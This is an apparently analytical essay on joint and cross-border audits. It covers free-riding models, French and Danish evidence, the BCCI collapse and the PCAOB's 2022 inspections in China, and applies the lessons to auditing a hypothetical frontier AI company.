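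Swedish law makes it possible to study companies whose managers did not volunteer for a second auditor. A large enough minority of shareholders, such as holders of a third of the shares represented at a general meeting, can ask the county administrative board to appoint one. The financial regulator can also appoint an auditor to work alongside a bank's own. If a regulator could do the same at AI companies, the results would no longer come only from volunteers. But regulators would tend to choose companies they already suspected, which would bias the results the other way by associating second auditors with more problems. Choosing companies at random would avoid both biases, but there are so few frontier developers that the results would still depend heavily on chance.

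## Free-riding and the division of work between two auditors

Denmark's lunch auditors could attend just a few meetings because no rule set how much work they had to do. Requiring each auditor to do a minimum share would help, but two auditors who both do substantial work can still gather weaker evidence than one auditor alone. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) explained why in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, the first theoretical study of joint audits.

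If two firms each estimate the value of Pellworth's data centres, the first may put less effort into its estimate because it expects a second. Supporters of joint audits often argue that a second piece of evidence can't do any harm, since the auditors can ignore it if it is worthless. That argument holds only if the first firm works as hard as it would have worked alone.

### How a second auditor can weaken the evidence

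Deng and colleagues compare an audit by one big firm, a joint audit by two big firms, and a joint audit by a big firm and a small one. The auditors decide how much evidence to gather. Gathering evidence costs money, but it makes the auditors less likely to miss an error, which would expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputations. Deng and colleagues assume that a big firm can gather evidence more cheaply than a small one and bears more of the loss when an error comes to light.

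In the model, two big firms together gather evidence as precise as one big firm would, for a lower fee. A big firm and a small one together gather less precise evidence than the big firm alone. This mixed pair also charges less than the big firm alone if the small firm is nearly as efficient as the big one and the big firm bears most of the loss.

The simplified version below is not Deng and colleagues' own model, but it gives the same pattern. An auditor who gathers an amount of evidence x pays

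c·x² ÷ 2

where c is higher for a less efficient auditor. Because x is squared, each additional piece of evidence costs more than the last, as it would for a firm rushing to finish everything before a deadline. If the auditors gather X in total, the expected loss from missed errors is

L ÷ (1 + X)

and the auditors divide that loss between them.

An auditor keeps working as long as a little more evidence saves it more than it costs. A single firm bears the whole loss, so with L = 48 and c = 1, it stops when x = 48 ÷ (1 + x)². The solution is x = 3, because 48 ÷ 4² = 3.

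With two equal firms, each bears half the loss and stops when its own x equals 24 ÷ (1 + X)². Each gathers 1.5, so the total is again 3. Each firm does less because it has less to lose, but the work is also easier when split between them, and the two effects cancel out. The firms still free-ride, because each ignores the benefit of its work to the other. If each had to bear the full loss of 48, they would gather about 3.94 in total.

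Now replace one of the two with a small firm whose c is 4, and keep dividing the loss equally:

| Who does the audit | Evidence from each firm | Total evidence | Cost of the work | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Two big firms | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 12 |
| A big firm and a small one | 1.98 and 0.50 | 2.48 | 2.46 | 13.8 |

The total falls because half of the loss would now fall on a firm that gathers little evidence because it finds evidence expensive. The big firm does more than it would with an equal partner, since it knows its partner will do little. But it doesn't return to 3, because it has only half as much to lose as it would alone.

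Deng and colleagues assume that the big firm bears more of the loss, so dividing it equally exaggerates the problem. If the big firm bears three-quarters of the loss, total evidence rises to about 2.76. It reaches 3 only if the big firm bears all of the loss, and then the small firm does nothing.

The example also matches the result on fees, if fees must cover both the work and the expected loss. One big firm would then charge 16.5 and the big–small pair about 16.3, but with a much less efficient partner (c = 10), the pair would charge about 16.8.

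These results leave out the fixed cost of working together, such as planning meetings. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that two big firms could cost more than one if this fixed cost is large enough (above 2.25 in the example). The higher fees in France are therefore consistent with the model but don't confirm it. Biswas and colleagues interpret those fees as payment for extra effort, which is the opposite of free-riding.

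Regulators have often favoured the pairing that does worst in the model. The European Commission considered requiring large companies to hire at least one firm from outside the Big Four, and Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that Britain's competition authority recommended the same for most large British companies. Both wanted to help smaller firms grow, but Deng and colleagues warn that such a rule could lower audit quality.

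In a paired audit, the "small" auditor could be a large and skilled organisation, because "small" in the model depends on how hard it is for an auditor to gather evidence (c) and how much it loses if the audit misses something. If export controls kept a Chinese auditor away from Pellworth's weights, and it needed an escort and an interpreter for every interview, its c would be high however good its staff were.

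### Which pairs do better

French companies choose many different pairs of auditors, so researchers can compare pairs within one country. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found, in a sample of 261 company-years, that profit-raising abnormal accruals were smallest at companies with two Big Four auditors, larger at those with one, and largest at those with none. This is the order one would expect if big firms gather better evidence.

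*The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality* (Lobo, Paugam and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite for goodwill. When a company buys another business for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the excess as goodwill. If the business later does badly, the company must write the goodwill down. This write-down, called an impairment, reduces the company's profit. Managers can put it off by forecasting a recovery, so the result depends heavily on whether the auditors challenge the forecast.

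The 2013 version of the study, *Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Conservatism*, covers 91 large and medium-sized French companies from 2006 to 2009, for a total of 316 company-years. A company whose shares are worth less than the net assets in its accounts probably needs a write-down, and in those cases the two kinds of pair differed sharply:

| Share of company-years with an impairment | Two Big Four firms | Mixed pair |
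|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 52% | 35% |
| Market value below the value in the accounts | 43% | 67% |

The difference remained after Lobo and colleagues adjusted for size, debt, growth and other factors. They got similar results when they used low profits or weak cash flow to identify companies in trouble. According to the published version, mixed pairs' clients also booked larger impairments in such cases.

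Lobo and colleagues argue that pairing a Big Four firm with a smaller one makes the audit more independent than pairing two Big Four firms. Two Big Four firms would share the damage from a scandal about equally, so each may leave it to the other to confront the client, and then neither does. In a mixed pair, the Big Four firm has most of the money and reputation at stake and can't count on its partner to protect it.

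A case from 2007 supports their assumption about who pays. KPMG and a small firm, Cofirec, had jointly audited the perfume chain Marionnaud, whose accounts for 2002 to 2004 contained misstatements. The French markets regulator fined KPMG €100,000 and one of its partners €40,000. It cleared Cofirec because, in its view, so small a firm could not have caught the errors when it reviewed KPMG's work. This gives the big firm a strong reason to be careful, but a firm that is too weak to check anything can escape blame. An auditor with poor access to Pellworth would have the same excuse.

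Deng's model and Lobo and colleagues' argument can both be right because they concern different halves of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. A mixed pair could find fewer errors but report a larger share of those it finds.

The evidence on independence is suggestive. Lobo and colleagues couldn't observe independence, so they inferred it partly by ruling out competence, since two Big Four firms are unlikely to be less competent than a mixed pair. They also checked annual reports for 40 items of information about impairment tests, most of which the accounting rules require. When business was bad, companies with two Big Four auditors disclosed less, while those with mixed pairs disclosed more. An auditor who lets a client leave out a required item probably knows the rule, so these omissions are a more direct sign of leniency. However, the difference was significant at the 5 percent level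 for only one of the three ways of identifying companies in trouble.

More write-downs also don't necessarily mean more accurate accounts, especially in years that include the 2008 crash, when share prices fell for reasons unrelated to any particular company. And Lobo and colleagues found no difference in abnormal accruals between the two kinds of pair, so they didn't reproduce Francis and colleagues' result even on a similar measure.

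Other studies don't settle the matter. Lobo and colleagues cite Chihi and Mhirsi's study of 891 French observations, in which mixed pairs did better on accruals than two Big Four firms. They also cite Marmousez's study of 177 companies in 2003, in which clients of mixed pairs reported bad news sooner than good news, while clients of two Big Four firms did not. Marmousez suggests that two large firms use such similar methods that they rely on each other too easily. Still, most of the academic experts Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted thought two Big Four firms would give the best audit.

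The largest study, *Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), compared six types of auditor pair at 440 companies in France, Morocco and Tunisia from 2014 to 2023. Most differences were not statistically significant, either within countries or between them, and including a firm that specialised in the client's industry usually made no significant difference. One interpretation is that compulsory joint audits bring weak pairs up to the level of strong ones. But the study provides little evidence about the smaller countries, because Tunisia contributed only 300 of the 4,400 company-years, an average of 50 for each type of pair.

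So the French evidence doesn't support a general preference for pairing two strong auditors or for pairing a strong one with a weak one. Marmousez's explanation may be more useful for choosing rival auditors than the labels "big" and "small". Two auditors with different training and methods are less likely to make the same assumption, which is one advantage an American and a Chinese auditor could have over two American ones.

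### When an even split makes things worse

French rules push the two firms towards an equal division of work. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that the regulator presumes a split of hours and fees is balanced if it is no more uneven than 60–40. This seems sensible given Denmark's experience.

Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß (2018) found that balanced audits in France had lower quality and higher fees than unbalanced ones. They measured quality by abnormal accruals and by signs that companies had raised reported profits to reach a round number, such as reporting €49.8 million as €50 million. If many companies do this, the second digit of reported profits is zero more often, and nine less often, than in naturally occurring figures.

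An uneven division could be better because it gives more of the work to the firm that can do it more cheaply. In the simplified model above, suppose the two firms gather 3 units of evidence in total. This costs least, 3.6, when the big firm gathers 2.4 and the small one 0.6. If a rule makes each gather 1.5, the same amount of evidence costs 5.6. The firms will then charge more, gather less, or both. Dijkgraaf and colleagues mention another explanation from the study, that free-riding and poor communication may be worse when neither firm is clearly in charge.

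The result on fees is stronger than the one on quality. The fee estimates compare each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. The quality result relies on abnormal accruals, whose weaknesses Haak and colleagues acknowledge, and on digits, where a broader test found no significant deviation in one of the two groups. The study also uses each firm's share of the fee as a stand-in for its share of the work, because hours aren't public. A small firm that charges less per hour would therefore appear to do less work than it does.

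In Danish data, by contrast, Thinggaard and Kiertzner found that balanced audits were cheaper, though only at large companies. They suggested that audit firms might have been competing to be the one clients kept after the two-auditor rule ended.

How the firms divide the tasks may matter as much as how many hours each gets. French auditors commonly divide a group's subsidiaries by business or region, and the parent company's accounts by activity, such as purchases or tax. For the final step, combining the subsidiaries into one set of accounts, they may divide the topics or leave most of the work to one firm. Pellworth's auditors could divide the work by site or by topic. Dividing it by topic would probably be better for finding the circular deal with the builder, because whoever examined related payments would follow them across every site.

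Deloitte, which shares the audit of the Dutch airline KLM, described some of the difficulties to Dijkgraaf and colleagues. It doesn't have continuous access to all the information, because the other firm holds some of it. The two firms have to compromise on their tools, and they divide some tasks unnaturally to share the work and fees fairly. Deloitte is not neutral, since a single audit would mean more work for whichever firm won it, but its complaints are specific, and all of them would probably be worse between rivals. If American and Chinese auditors each insisted on half of everything, they could split tests that only make sense together.

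### Whether auditors relax when another firm will check

*Who's Watching?* (Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander, 2019) tested this directly in an experiment with 47 senior auditors and partners from one Big Four firm in the Netherlands. Each participant judged whether it was reasonable to assume that a company would stay in business. Some expected another audit firm to review their judgement, as in a joint audit. Others expected a review inside their own firm or no review.

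The auditors who expected a joint audit were the least sceptical of the company. Among the 33 participants who correctly answered questions about their own situation, scores averaged 3.14 with a joint audit, 2.11 with no review and 1.23 with an internal review (higher scores mean less doubt). In the full group, a difference this large between a joint audit and an internal review would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the type of review had no effect.

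Participants in all three groups spent about the same amount of time, considered about as many facts, and felt similarly accountable. So the joint auditors didn't do less work by any measure in the experiment, but they judged the same kind of evidence more leniently. Hoos and colleagues suggest that auditors may be less cautious when two firms share the responsibility and the consequences of a mistake.

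This experiment was small, with roughly 16 people in each group, and 14 of the 47 participants failed the questions that checked whether they understood their situation. The participants also came from a country where joint audits are rare and from a type of firm that generally opposes them. Auditors who regularly work in pairs might behave differently.

The experiment measured one auditor's judgement, whereas a joint audit combines two. Even if each auditor is somewhat less sceptical, the pair may raise more doubts than one auditor would. In *Joint audit – a means to reduce bias and enhance scepticism in financial statement audits?*, Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam argue that joint audits could help auditors overcome their biases, particularly the habit of looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe. A colleague who has worked with the same client for years is less likely to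 question a shared assumption than someone from another firm.

Still, the internal reviewers' good result weakens the case for joint audits. Like the audits led by two partners from one firm, it suggests that some of the benefit of a second review doesn't require a second firm.

### Playing one auditor against the other

A client with two auditors can look for the more lenient one and use its opinion to pressure the other, which researchers call internal opinion shopping. In a 2012 draft of their model, summarised by Lobo and colleagues, Deng and co-authors concluded that this would make joint auditors less independent, whether both firms were big or one was small. Bribing two auditors would cost more than bribing one, but the chance to shop between them would outweigh the extra cost, and managers would manipulate profits more.

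People in the business have raised the same concern. Haak and colleagues report that it was one of the arguments for ending the Danish rule. A partner at PwC in France told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that clients may be tempted to do it, but PwC is a Big Four firm, and in France those firms mostly dislike joint audits and have a stake in the debate over them. Neither account shows how often it happens.

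Two auditors may also be harder for a client to pressure. Each receives only part of the fee, so each loses less if the client replaces it. French auditors have six-year terms, which makes it difficult to threaten them with dismissal. Deloitte listed a stronger position in discussions with KLM as one of the two advantages of sharing the audit. Appointing the two firms in different years may help too, because one already knows the client well when the other arrives. Chihi and Mhirsi found lower abnormal accruals when the auditors' terms were staggered.

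Whether shopping works depends mainly on how much one lenient auditor can help the client. If Pellworth's American auditor accepts the builder's subscriptions as real income and the Chinese auditor doesn't, both opinions would appear in the report under the French rules, so Pellworth would gain little from winning over only one auditor. Winning over one would help much more if the two had to agree on a single opinion, or if each accepted the other's conclusions about the half of the company the other had audited.

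With auditors from rival countries, Pellworth could tell the American auditor that any criticism would help Beijing, or tell each auditor that the other had misunderstood a test for political reasons. Appealing to an auditor's national loyalty would work even if governments paid all the fees and the company couldn't dismiss anyone, whereas shopping for a lenient accountant works only if the accountant wants to keep the client.

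### When the auditors distrust each other

Free-riding requires some trust. An American auditor can leave a test to a Chinese auditor only if the American believes the result.

In the simplified model, if two equal auditors each bear half the loss but ignore everything the other finds, each gathers 2.26 units of evidence, about 50 percent more than when they trust each other. Their work costs 5.1 in total, compared with 2.25 for the trusting pair and 4.5 for a single firm. Yet each auditor has less evidence it believes than a single firm would, because it still bears only half the loss.

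Outsiders gain more evidence when the auditors run different tests. Someone who trusted both auditors would have evidence worth 4.52 if their tests were entirely different, but little more than 2.26 if the tests were identical. Matching results from identical tests would at least make it less likely that either auditor had lied.

Rival governments may not split a loss as two accounting firms do. If Pellworth's models helped criminals attack power grids in both countries, the damage in one would not reduce the damage in the other. With a full loss of 48 each, and no trust, each auditor would gather 3 units of evidence at a total cost of 9. Each would gather as much as a single firm does, so the pair would duplicate the work at twice the cost. This calculation assumes that the auditors care about their governments' losses, which an inspector on a fixed salary may not.

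Tax inspectors already work in pairs with opposed interests. When a company operates in two countries, both tax authorities may claim the same profit, and a joint tax audit lets them examine the records together and agree on how to divide it. In *An Economic Analysis of Joint Tax Audits*, Dyck, Kourouxous and Lorenz (2025) write that the two authorities are more adversarial than the joint auditors in Deng's model and have weaker incentives to free-ride. Each authority wants the revenue for itself, so neither can safely leave the work to the other.

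The problem in their model is instead that a joint tax audit needs both authorities' consent, and one may refuse even when the audit would save money overall. For example, a joint audit might cost each country €100,000 in extra coordination but save one €300,000 in later disputes and the other only €50,000. The second country would refuse, although the two together would save a net €150,000. Dyck and colleagues suggest that in some cases the high-tax country should pay part of the low-tax country's costs. Similarly, if Washington valued Chinese confirmation of Pellworth's safety more than Beijing did, it might have to pay for the Chinese team.

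Joint tax audits are rare. Dyck and colleagues cite a count of 232 worldwide by 2020, of which Germany started 113. Early reports suggest that most of them settled the dispute. The audits also required specialised staff and extra effort to deal with differences in language, law and procedure. Most pilot projects began in EU countries, which compete for tax revenue but cooperate on almost everything else, so any distrust between them is mild compared with that between the United States and China.

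Distrust could also make the cross-review better in some ways and worse in others. A Chinese auditor would probably read an American file more critically than a partner firm would, since finding a mistake would be welcome at home. But an American auditor who knew this would write down less, especially about doubts and failed tests, which would make the file less useful to any reviewer. For the most important tests, the two auditors could avoid relying on each other's files by running the tests together, watching the same equipment and each keeping a copy of the results. They would then need to repeat separately only the tests that are cheap or easy to fake.

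## BCCI and Chinese companies listed in New York: audits across borders

The two firms in a French joint audit work under one country's law and can read each other's files. Until 1987, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) also had two auditors, but they audited separate parts of the bank, based in different countries, and neither had the right to examine all of it. Regulators closed BCCI in 1991, ending a multibillion-dollar fraud that affected depositors in more than 60 countries.

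For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from checking the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. They allowed the inspections in 2022, after Congress had threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares.

### A bank in two halves

Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in Luxembourg in 1972. By the end of 1975 he had a Luxembourg holding company with two banks under it, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. The group did little business in either place and ran its affairs from London. The Treasury minister Anthony Nelson described this structure in a Commons debate and called its guiding principle "divide and deceive" (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 November 1992 vol 213 cc523-94*, 1992). The Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries, the Cayman bank had 63 in 28, and other companies in the group ran 255 more offices.

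Ernst & Whinney (later Ernst & Young) audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank. Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank from 1975. By 1986 Ernst & Whinney was auditing 12 of the group's companies and Price Waterhouse 19.

Masihur Rahman, BCCI's finance chief, told US senators that he had insisted on two large audit firms as a safeguard. He couldn't see the branches' loan files, so he relied on the auditors to examine them. He also said the arrangement was weak when two companies in a group dealt with each other, because anyone who knew only one company's position would see only half of the transaction.

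Suppose the Cayman bank has lent $100 million to a shipping company that can't repay it. The Luxembourg bank then lends $100 million to a front company, which uses the money to pay off the shipping company's debt. The Cayman bank's auditor sees a loan repaid in full, and the Luxembourg bank's auditor sees a new loan with a signed contract and no missed payments. The group has still lost $100 million, but only someone who can follow the money between the banks will notice.

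BCCI's managers routinely left deposits out of the books and invented loans, and some large customers helped by sending the auditors false confirmations. The managers also moved money in circles through ICIC, a Cayman group whose funds they controlled. Those circular payments alone may have hidden as much as $1 billion. *BCCI's Criminality*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on the bank, compares the operation to a Ponzi scheme that covered current expenses with new customers' deposits.

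The bank's supervisors had also divided it up. Luxembourg didn't supervise BCCI because it did no banking there, the Caymans supervised none of the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England considered BCCI foreign. *The Regulators*, another chapter of the Senate report, concludes that nobody could monitor the bank adequately because both its supervision and its auditing were split. So the split between auditors wasn't the only cause of the damage. A single competent supervisor might have demanded a single auditor much sooner.

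### The loss that Ernst & Whinney learned of late

In 1985 the treasury of the Cayman bank, which invested the group's spare cash, reported losses of about $500 million, roughly equal to BCCI's capital. According to Rahman, it had built up $11 billion of positions in securities and commodities, though the board's limit was $1 billion. BCCI blamed unauthorised trades by one junior officer.

Price Waterhouse, which audited the Cayman bank, accepted that explanation and didn't press for a full review of the treasury. The officer later told associates that there had been no sudden trading loss. He said that Abedi and his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, had been inflating profits for years, and that he had agreed to take the blame so the auditors would not look further back.

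Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company that owned the Cayman bank, yet it told the House of Commons that it first heard about the treasury's problems on 13 February 1986. The news shook the firm's confidence in Naqvi, but Price Waterhouse still trusted him. In May 1986 Ernst & Whinney told BCCI that it would resign unless it could audit the whole group and management improved. After months of talks it resigned anyway and declined to say why.

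This is probably the best evidence in the affair for having a second auditor. Two firms looked at the same event, and one became suspicious. (Ernst & Whinney gave this account after the collapse, when it had reason to stress its early doubts, but it did resign.) Those doubts didn't help depositors, though a French-style joint report could have disclosed them five years before the bank closed. A paired auditor who could only resign in silence would do similarly little for the public.

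### Four more years with a single auditor

Price Waterhouse took over the whole audit in 1987, with the supervisors' encouragement. Ten days after BCCI closed, a Treasury minister said in a written answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 July 1991 vol 195 cc36-7W*, 1991) that the change had helped the auditors understand transactions within the group, and so helped uncover the fraud. Nelson agreed the following year, but gave equal credit to the college of supervisors, a group of national regulators who began meeting about BCCI, also in about 1987. Because the two changes coincided, it's hard to say how much each contributed. Both ministers were also defending heavily criticised British officials.

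One of Price Waterhouse's later findings does support them. In 1990 the firm found that BCCI had made new loans in Bahrain partly to repay bad loans elsewhere, and that managers had given it false information about who owned the borrowing companies. An auditor that saw only the Bahrain office would have struggled to discover this.

But the fraud lasted until 1991, and Price Waterhouse had seen much of the trouble years earlier. In its report on 1987, it raised concerns about loans of nearly $1 billion. One shipping group owed $318 million, or 23 percent of BCCI's capital. The group's repayments were below expectations, and BCCI probably couldn't have enforced its claim on the collateral. Another borrower, a Saudi businessman, owed interest, and BCCI had no record of contact with him that year. Price Waterhouse didn't require BCCI to set aside money for a possible loss on his account, provided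 he confirmed the balance and paid the year's interest. It then approved the accounts, and BCCI did not carry out the reforms it had promised.

In DeAngelo's terms, the new arrangement raised the chance of finding a fault but did little to raise the chance of reporting it. If Price Waterhouse's chance of finding a serious fault had doubled from 40 to 80 percent, but it reported only one in ten of the faults it found, audit quality, the product of the two chances, would have risen from 0.04 to 0.08.

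Price Waterhouse had financial reasons not to challenge BCCI. The bank paid its auditors about $5 million a year and had lent money to Price Waterhouse partners in Barbados and Panama. In 2006, 15 years after BCCI closed, the profession's disciplinary body fined the firm £150,000, a small fraction of one year's fee, plus £825,000 in costs. The fine was for the firm's clean opinions on the 1987, 1988 and 1989 accounts. According to Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006), those accounts had not properly disclosed the bank's relationship with ICIC.

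The firm maintained that BCCI had deceived it. The firm's chairman, quoted in Accountancy Age, cited the criminal convictions and a remark by Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official British inquiry. Bingham doubted that other auditors in the same position would have acted very differently. He knew the evidence well, but he was investigating the supervision of BCCI, not the quality of its audits. The House of Lords' *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001) also noted that he had worked in private, without power to compel witnesses. He relied heavily on notes of conversations between the Bank of England and Price Waterhouse, neither of which was neutral.

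Rahman's complaint is harder to answer. Many of the worst frauds took place at the Cayman bank, which Price Waterhouse had audited from the beginning, and he said some were so crude that a normal audit should have caught them. Rahman wasn't neutral either, since he had built the group's accounts from the auditors' figures. But if he was even partly right, splitting the audit between two firms can't explain why Price Waterhouse missed so much in its own half of the bank.

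### The informant and the last fifteen months

Price Waterhouse's breakthrough at BCCI came from a senior officer of the bank, who approached the firm in October 1989. Blackhurst (1992), in *'Deep Throat' started rout of BCCI*, retells Bingham's account of what happened. The officer spoke in hints and riddles, and some people at the firm didn't believe him. He pointed the auditors to false loans, fraudulent accounts in the Caymans and an unaudited ICIC company there. Managers had described this company as a dormant shell, but the auditors found that it was active and losing money.

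In early 1990 two Price Waterhouse partners met the head of banking supervision at the Bank of England. They entered the building separately, in case someone from BCCI saw them, and agreed that nobody would keep a record. Bingham thought they probably mentioned the informant. The official didn't remember it that way, and he took little action.

By April, Price Waterhouse had told the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful" and had estimated that the group needed at least $1.8 billion in support. Yet at the end of that month it signed a clean opinion on BCCI's 1989 accounts. The government of Abu Dhabi, which together with related institutions now owned more than 77 percent of BCCI, had promised to cover the losses, and the Bank of England had agreed to let the bank stay open. A note in the accounts mentioned the owners' support but gave readers little idea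 of how bad BCCI's finances were.

A public warning would probably have caused a run on the bank, and depositors would have lost money immediately. But without a warning, people kept depositing money for another 15 months, unaware of what the auditors knew. Everyone who knew (the auditor, the owner and the regulator) had some reason to hope that a quiet rescue would work.

The owner was also withholding information from its auditor. Abu Dhabi had kept Naqvi on as an adviser after he resigned, and in November 1990 Price Waterhouse learned that he was holding about 6,000 files, some describing deals that managers had never disclosed. The firm got access only after threatening to stop its investigation. In March 1991 the Bank of England formally commissioned Price Waterhouse to investigate, and in June the firm delivered a report describing fraud throughout the group. Regulators closed BCCI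 on 5 July.

Bingham blamed several parties for the delay. In extracts printed in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992), he criticised the Bank of England for relying too much on the auditors and for missing the messages they sent. He thought that Price Waterhouse should have described the fraud to the Bank more plainly as it emerged, and that the majority shareholders should have disclosed what they knew. His main proposal on auditors, which the government accepted, was to give them a legal duty to report relevant information to the Bank.

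BCCI is a strong argument against giving each auditor in a pair only part of the audit. It also suggests that full access for both would not be enough. Price Waterhouse could see the whole group from 1987, but depositors still learned nothing for four years because the firm took its doubts first to the managers and then privately to a regulator.

### Price Waterhouse in London and in New York

Even after 1987, BCCI's audit was divided among separate firms that shared the Price Waterhouse name. Like other large audit networks, Price Waterhouse was a set of separate national partnerships, each with its own clients, files and legal duties. The British firm relied on written summaries from firms in other countries when it signed the group's accounts.

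In October 1988 American prosecutors charged BCCI with laundering drug money. Early the next year the bank hired Price Waterhouse's American firm to design controls for its US offices. The American partners proposed a review of BCCI's standing with regulators around the world. BCCI limited their work to the issue of money laundering at the offices involved in the case.

The British firm already knew that BCCI had lent large sums against shares in First American, a Washington bank holding company. BCCI secretly controlled First American, in violation of US law. The London partners apparently never told their American colleagues about the loans, so the Americans did careful work on the US offices without learning the fact that US regulators most needed.

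National secrecy laws made this worse. When Price Waterhouse asked about customers of BCCI's Swiss affiliate, Swiss law prevented the affiliate's auditors from answering. Later, a US Senate subcommittee demanded the reports on BCCI held by Price Waterhouse's British firm. The firm refused, arguing that British law didn't allow it to hand them over and that an American subpoena couldn't reach it. Price Waterhouse's American firm said it had no papers on BCCI's business outside the United States. The senators had to work from fragments from the Federal Reserve and other sources. Audit papers were hard to get even from a close ally, so it is not surprising that they were harder to get from China.

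### Why China kept the inspectors out

After a series of American accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to check the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and question the people who did the work, but they don't repeat the audits. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), it inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the authorities had obstructed inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade.

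Working papers can contain contracts, customer records, bank confirmations and notes of board meetings. Chinese officials believed that some of this material could be a state secret if it came from a state-owned oil company or an internet company with data on hundreds of millions of people. Rules from 2009 required auditors to keep the papers in China and gave Chinese regulators the leading role in any inspection there. Since March 2020, China's Securities Law has also prohibited anyone from giving foreigners documents about securities business without official approval.

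Chinese audit firms therefore risked breaking Chinese law if they gave their files to the PCAOB, and broke the American rules they had accepted at registration if they withheld them. Until 2020 neither government had much reason to back down. Chinese companies could raise money in New York whether or not anyone inspected their auditors, so China lost very little by refusing access.

### How the delisting law changed the bargain

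Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the PCAOB had to decide each year whether a foreign authority was preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If it found obstruction three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in the companies that had used those firms for all three years.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021. Two more findings could have led to a ban in 2024, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. The National Law Review (2022) reported that about 200 companies were at risk. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022), estimated that their US-listed securities were worth about $1.5 trillion.

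A ban would have destroyed only part of that value, because the businesses would still exist and many could have moved their shares to Hong Kong. But even a 5 percent fall would have cost the owners $75 billion. China would have had to value the secrecy of its audit files very highly to accept that. American investors owned some of the shares, so carrying out the threat would have been expensive for the United States too. This may be why the law's timetable mattered, since officials who wanted to avoid a fight could otherwise easily have waited another year.

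The timing suggests that the threat worked. Agreements made in the 2010s had not produced complete access, and a new one followed within a year of the first finding. Other factors may have contributed, such as China's wish to reassure foreign investors, and we can't separate their effects from a single case. But it is hard to explain why China would have changed its position in 2022 if refusing had still carried no penalty.

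### What the 2022 agreement allows

The PCAOB signed the agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. According to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, the agreement consists of a general statement and two detailed protocols, one on inspections and one on investigations. As Davis Polk notes, the governments did not publish the text, so outsiders know it mainly from each side's summaries.

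The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, and it does not have to consult Chinese authorities first. This may be the most important term, because if Chinese officials could choose or veto files, they could keep inspectors away from the companies where something was wrong.

Inspectors may see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and keep information when they need it. For some sensitive items, such as personal data, American officials described a "view only" procedure, in which inspectors read the material but don't take it away. This form of managed access prevents bulk copying, but inspectors can still remember what they read. They may also have to defend a finding later without the document that proves it.

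The PCAOB may also interview and take testimony from everyone who worked on the audits it examines, and it describes this access as direct. China's securities regulator emphasized instead that the papers would pass through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both descriptions could be true of the same text. But a junior auditor in Shanghai will probably speak less freely about a state-owned client if a government official is in the room.

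In a statement quoted in *China-Based Companies* (2022), PCAOB chair Erica Williams cautiously said that the agreement gave complete access "on paper". The PCAOB had to decide by the end of the year whether China was still obstructing it, and it planned to have inspectors on site by mid-September so that it could base the decision on what happened in practice. Rival governments setting up a paired audit could likewise hold a trial inspection before either side declares itself satisfied.

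### The first inspections

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022. They concluded that Chinese authorities had complied, and in December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which stopped the count towards a trading ban. In the same month, Congress reduced the years of obstruction needed to trigger a ban from three to two.

The inspectors examined eight audits, four by KPMG's firm in mainland China and four by PwC's firm in Hong Kong. They included the kinds of client that China had previously put off limits, such as large state-owned companies. The results, published in May 2023, were poor:

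| Firm | Audits examined | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen (mainland China) | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 (75%) |

A serious deficiency here means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB also tends to choose audits where it expects problems, so seven out of eight isn't an estimate of the share of Chinese audits with serious deficiencies.

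The PCAOB said that the number of problems was similar to what it finds on first inspections in other countries, which suggests that firms do worse when an inspector has never visited before, whatever the inspector's nationality. The figures don't show that the Americans were looking for a reason to embarrass China. They also don't show that a rival inspector finds what a friendly one overlooks, because nobody has compared them with what Chinese regulators found in the same eight files.

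The PCAOB could also punish firms. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland China firm $3 million and its Hong Kong firm $4 million for failing to stop staff from sharing answers on internal training tests, some of which covered American auditing standards. The fines were not for faulty audits, but a few years earlier it would have been hard to imagine an American regulator fining major firms in China over their internal conduct.

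### What this kind of access would mean for an AI company

The PCAOB case is good evidence that a government will let a rival's inspectors read sensitive files if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. But the inspectors got less access than a paired auditor would need. They read files that Chinese audit firms had already prepared, and they didn't test anything at the companies themselves. A Chinese inspector with the same access at Pellworth would review the American auditor's work and never examine the models directly.

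The files were also mostly commercial records. A leaked customer list can hurt a company, but leaked model weights could let a competitor copy nearly all of an AI company's business. A penalty large enough to secure access to audit files might therefore not be enough to secure access to an AI lab.

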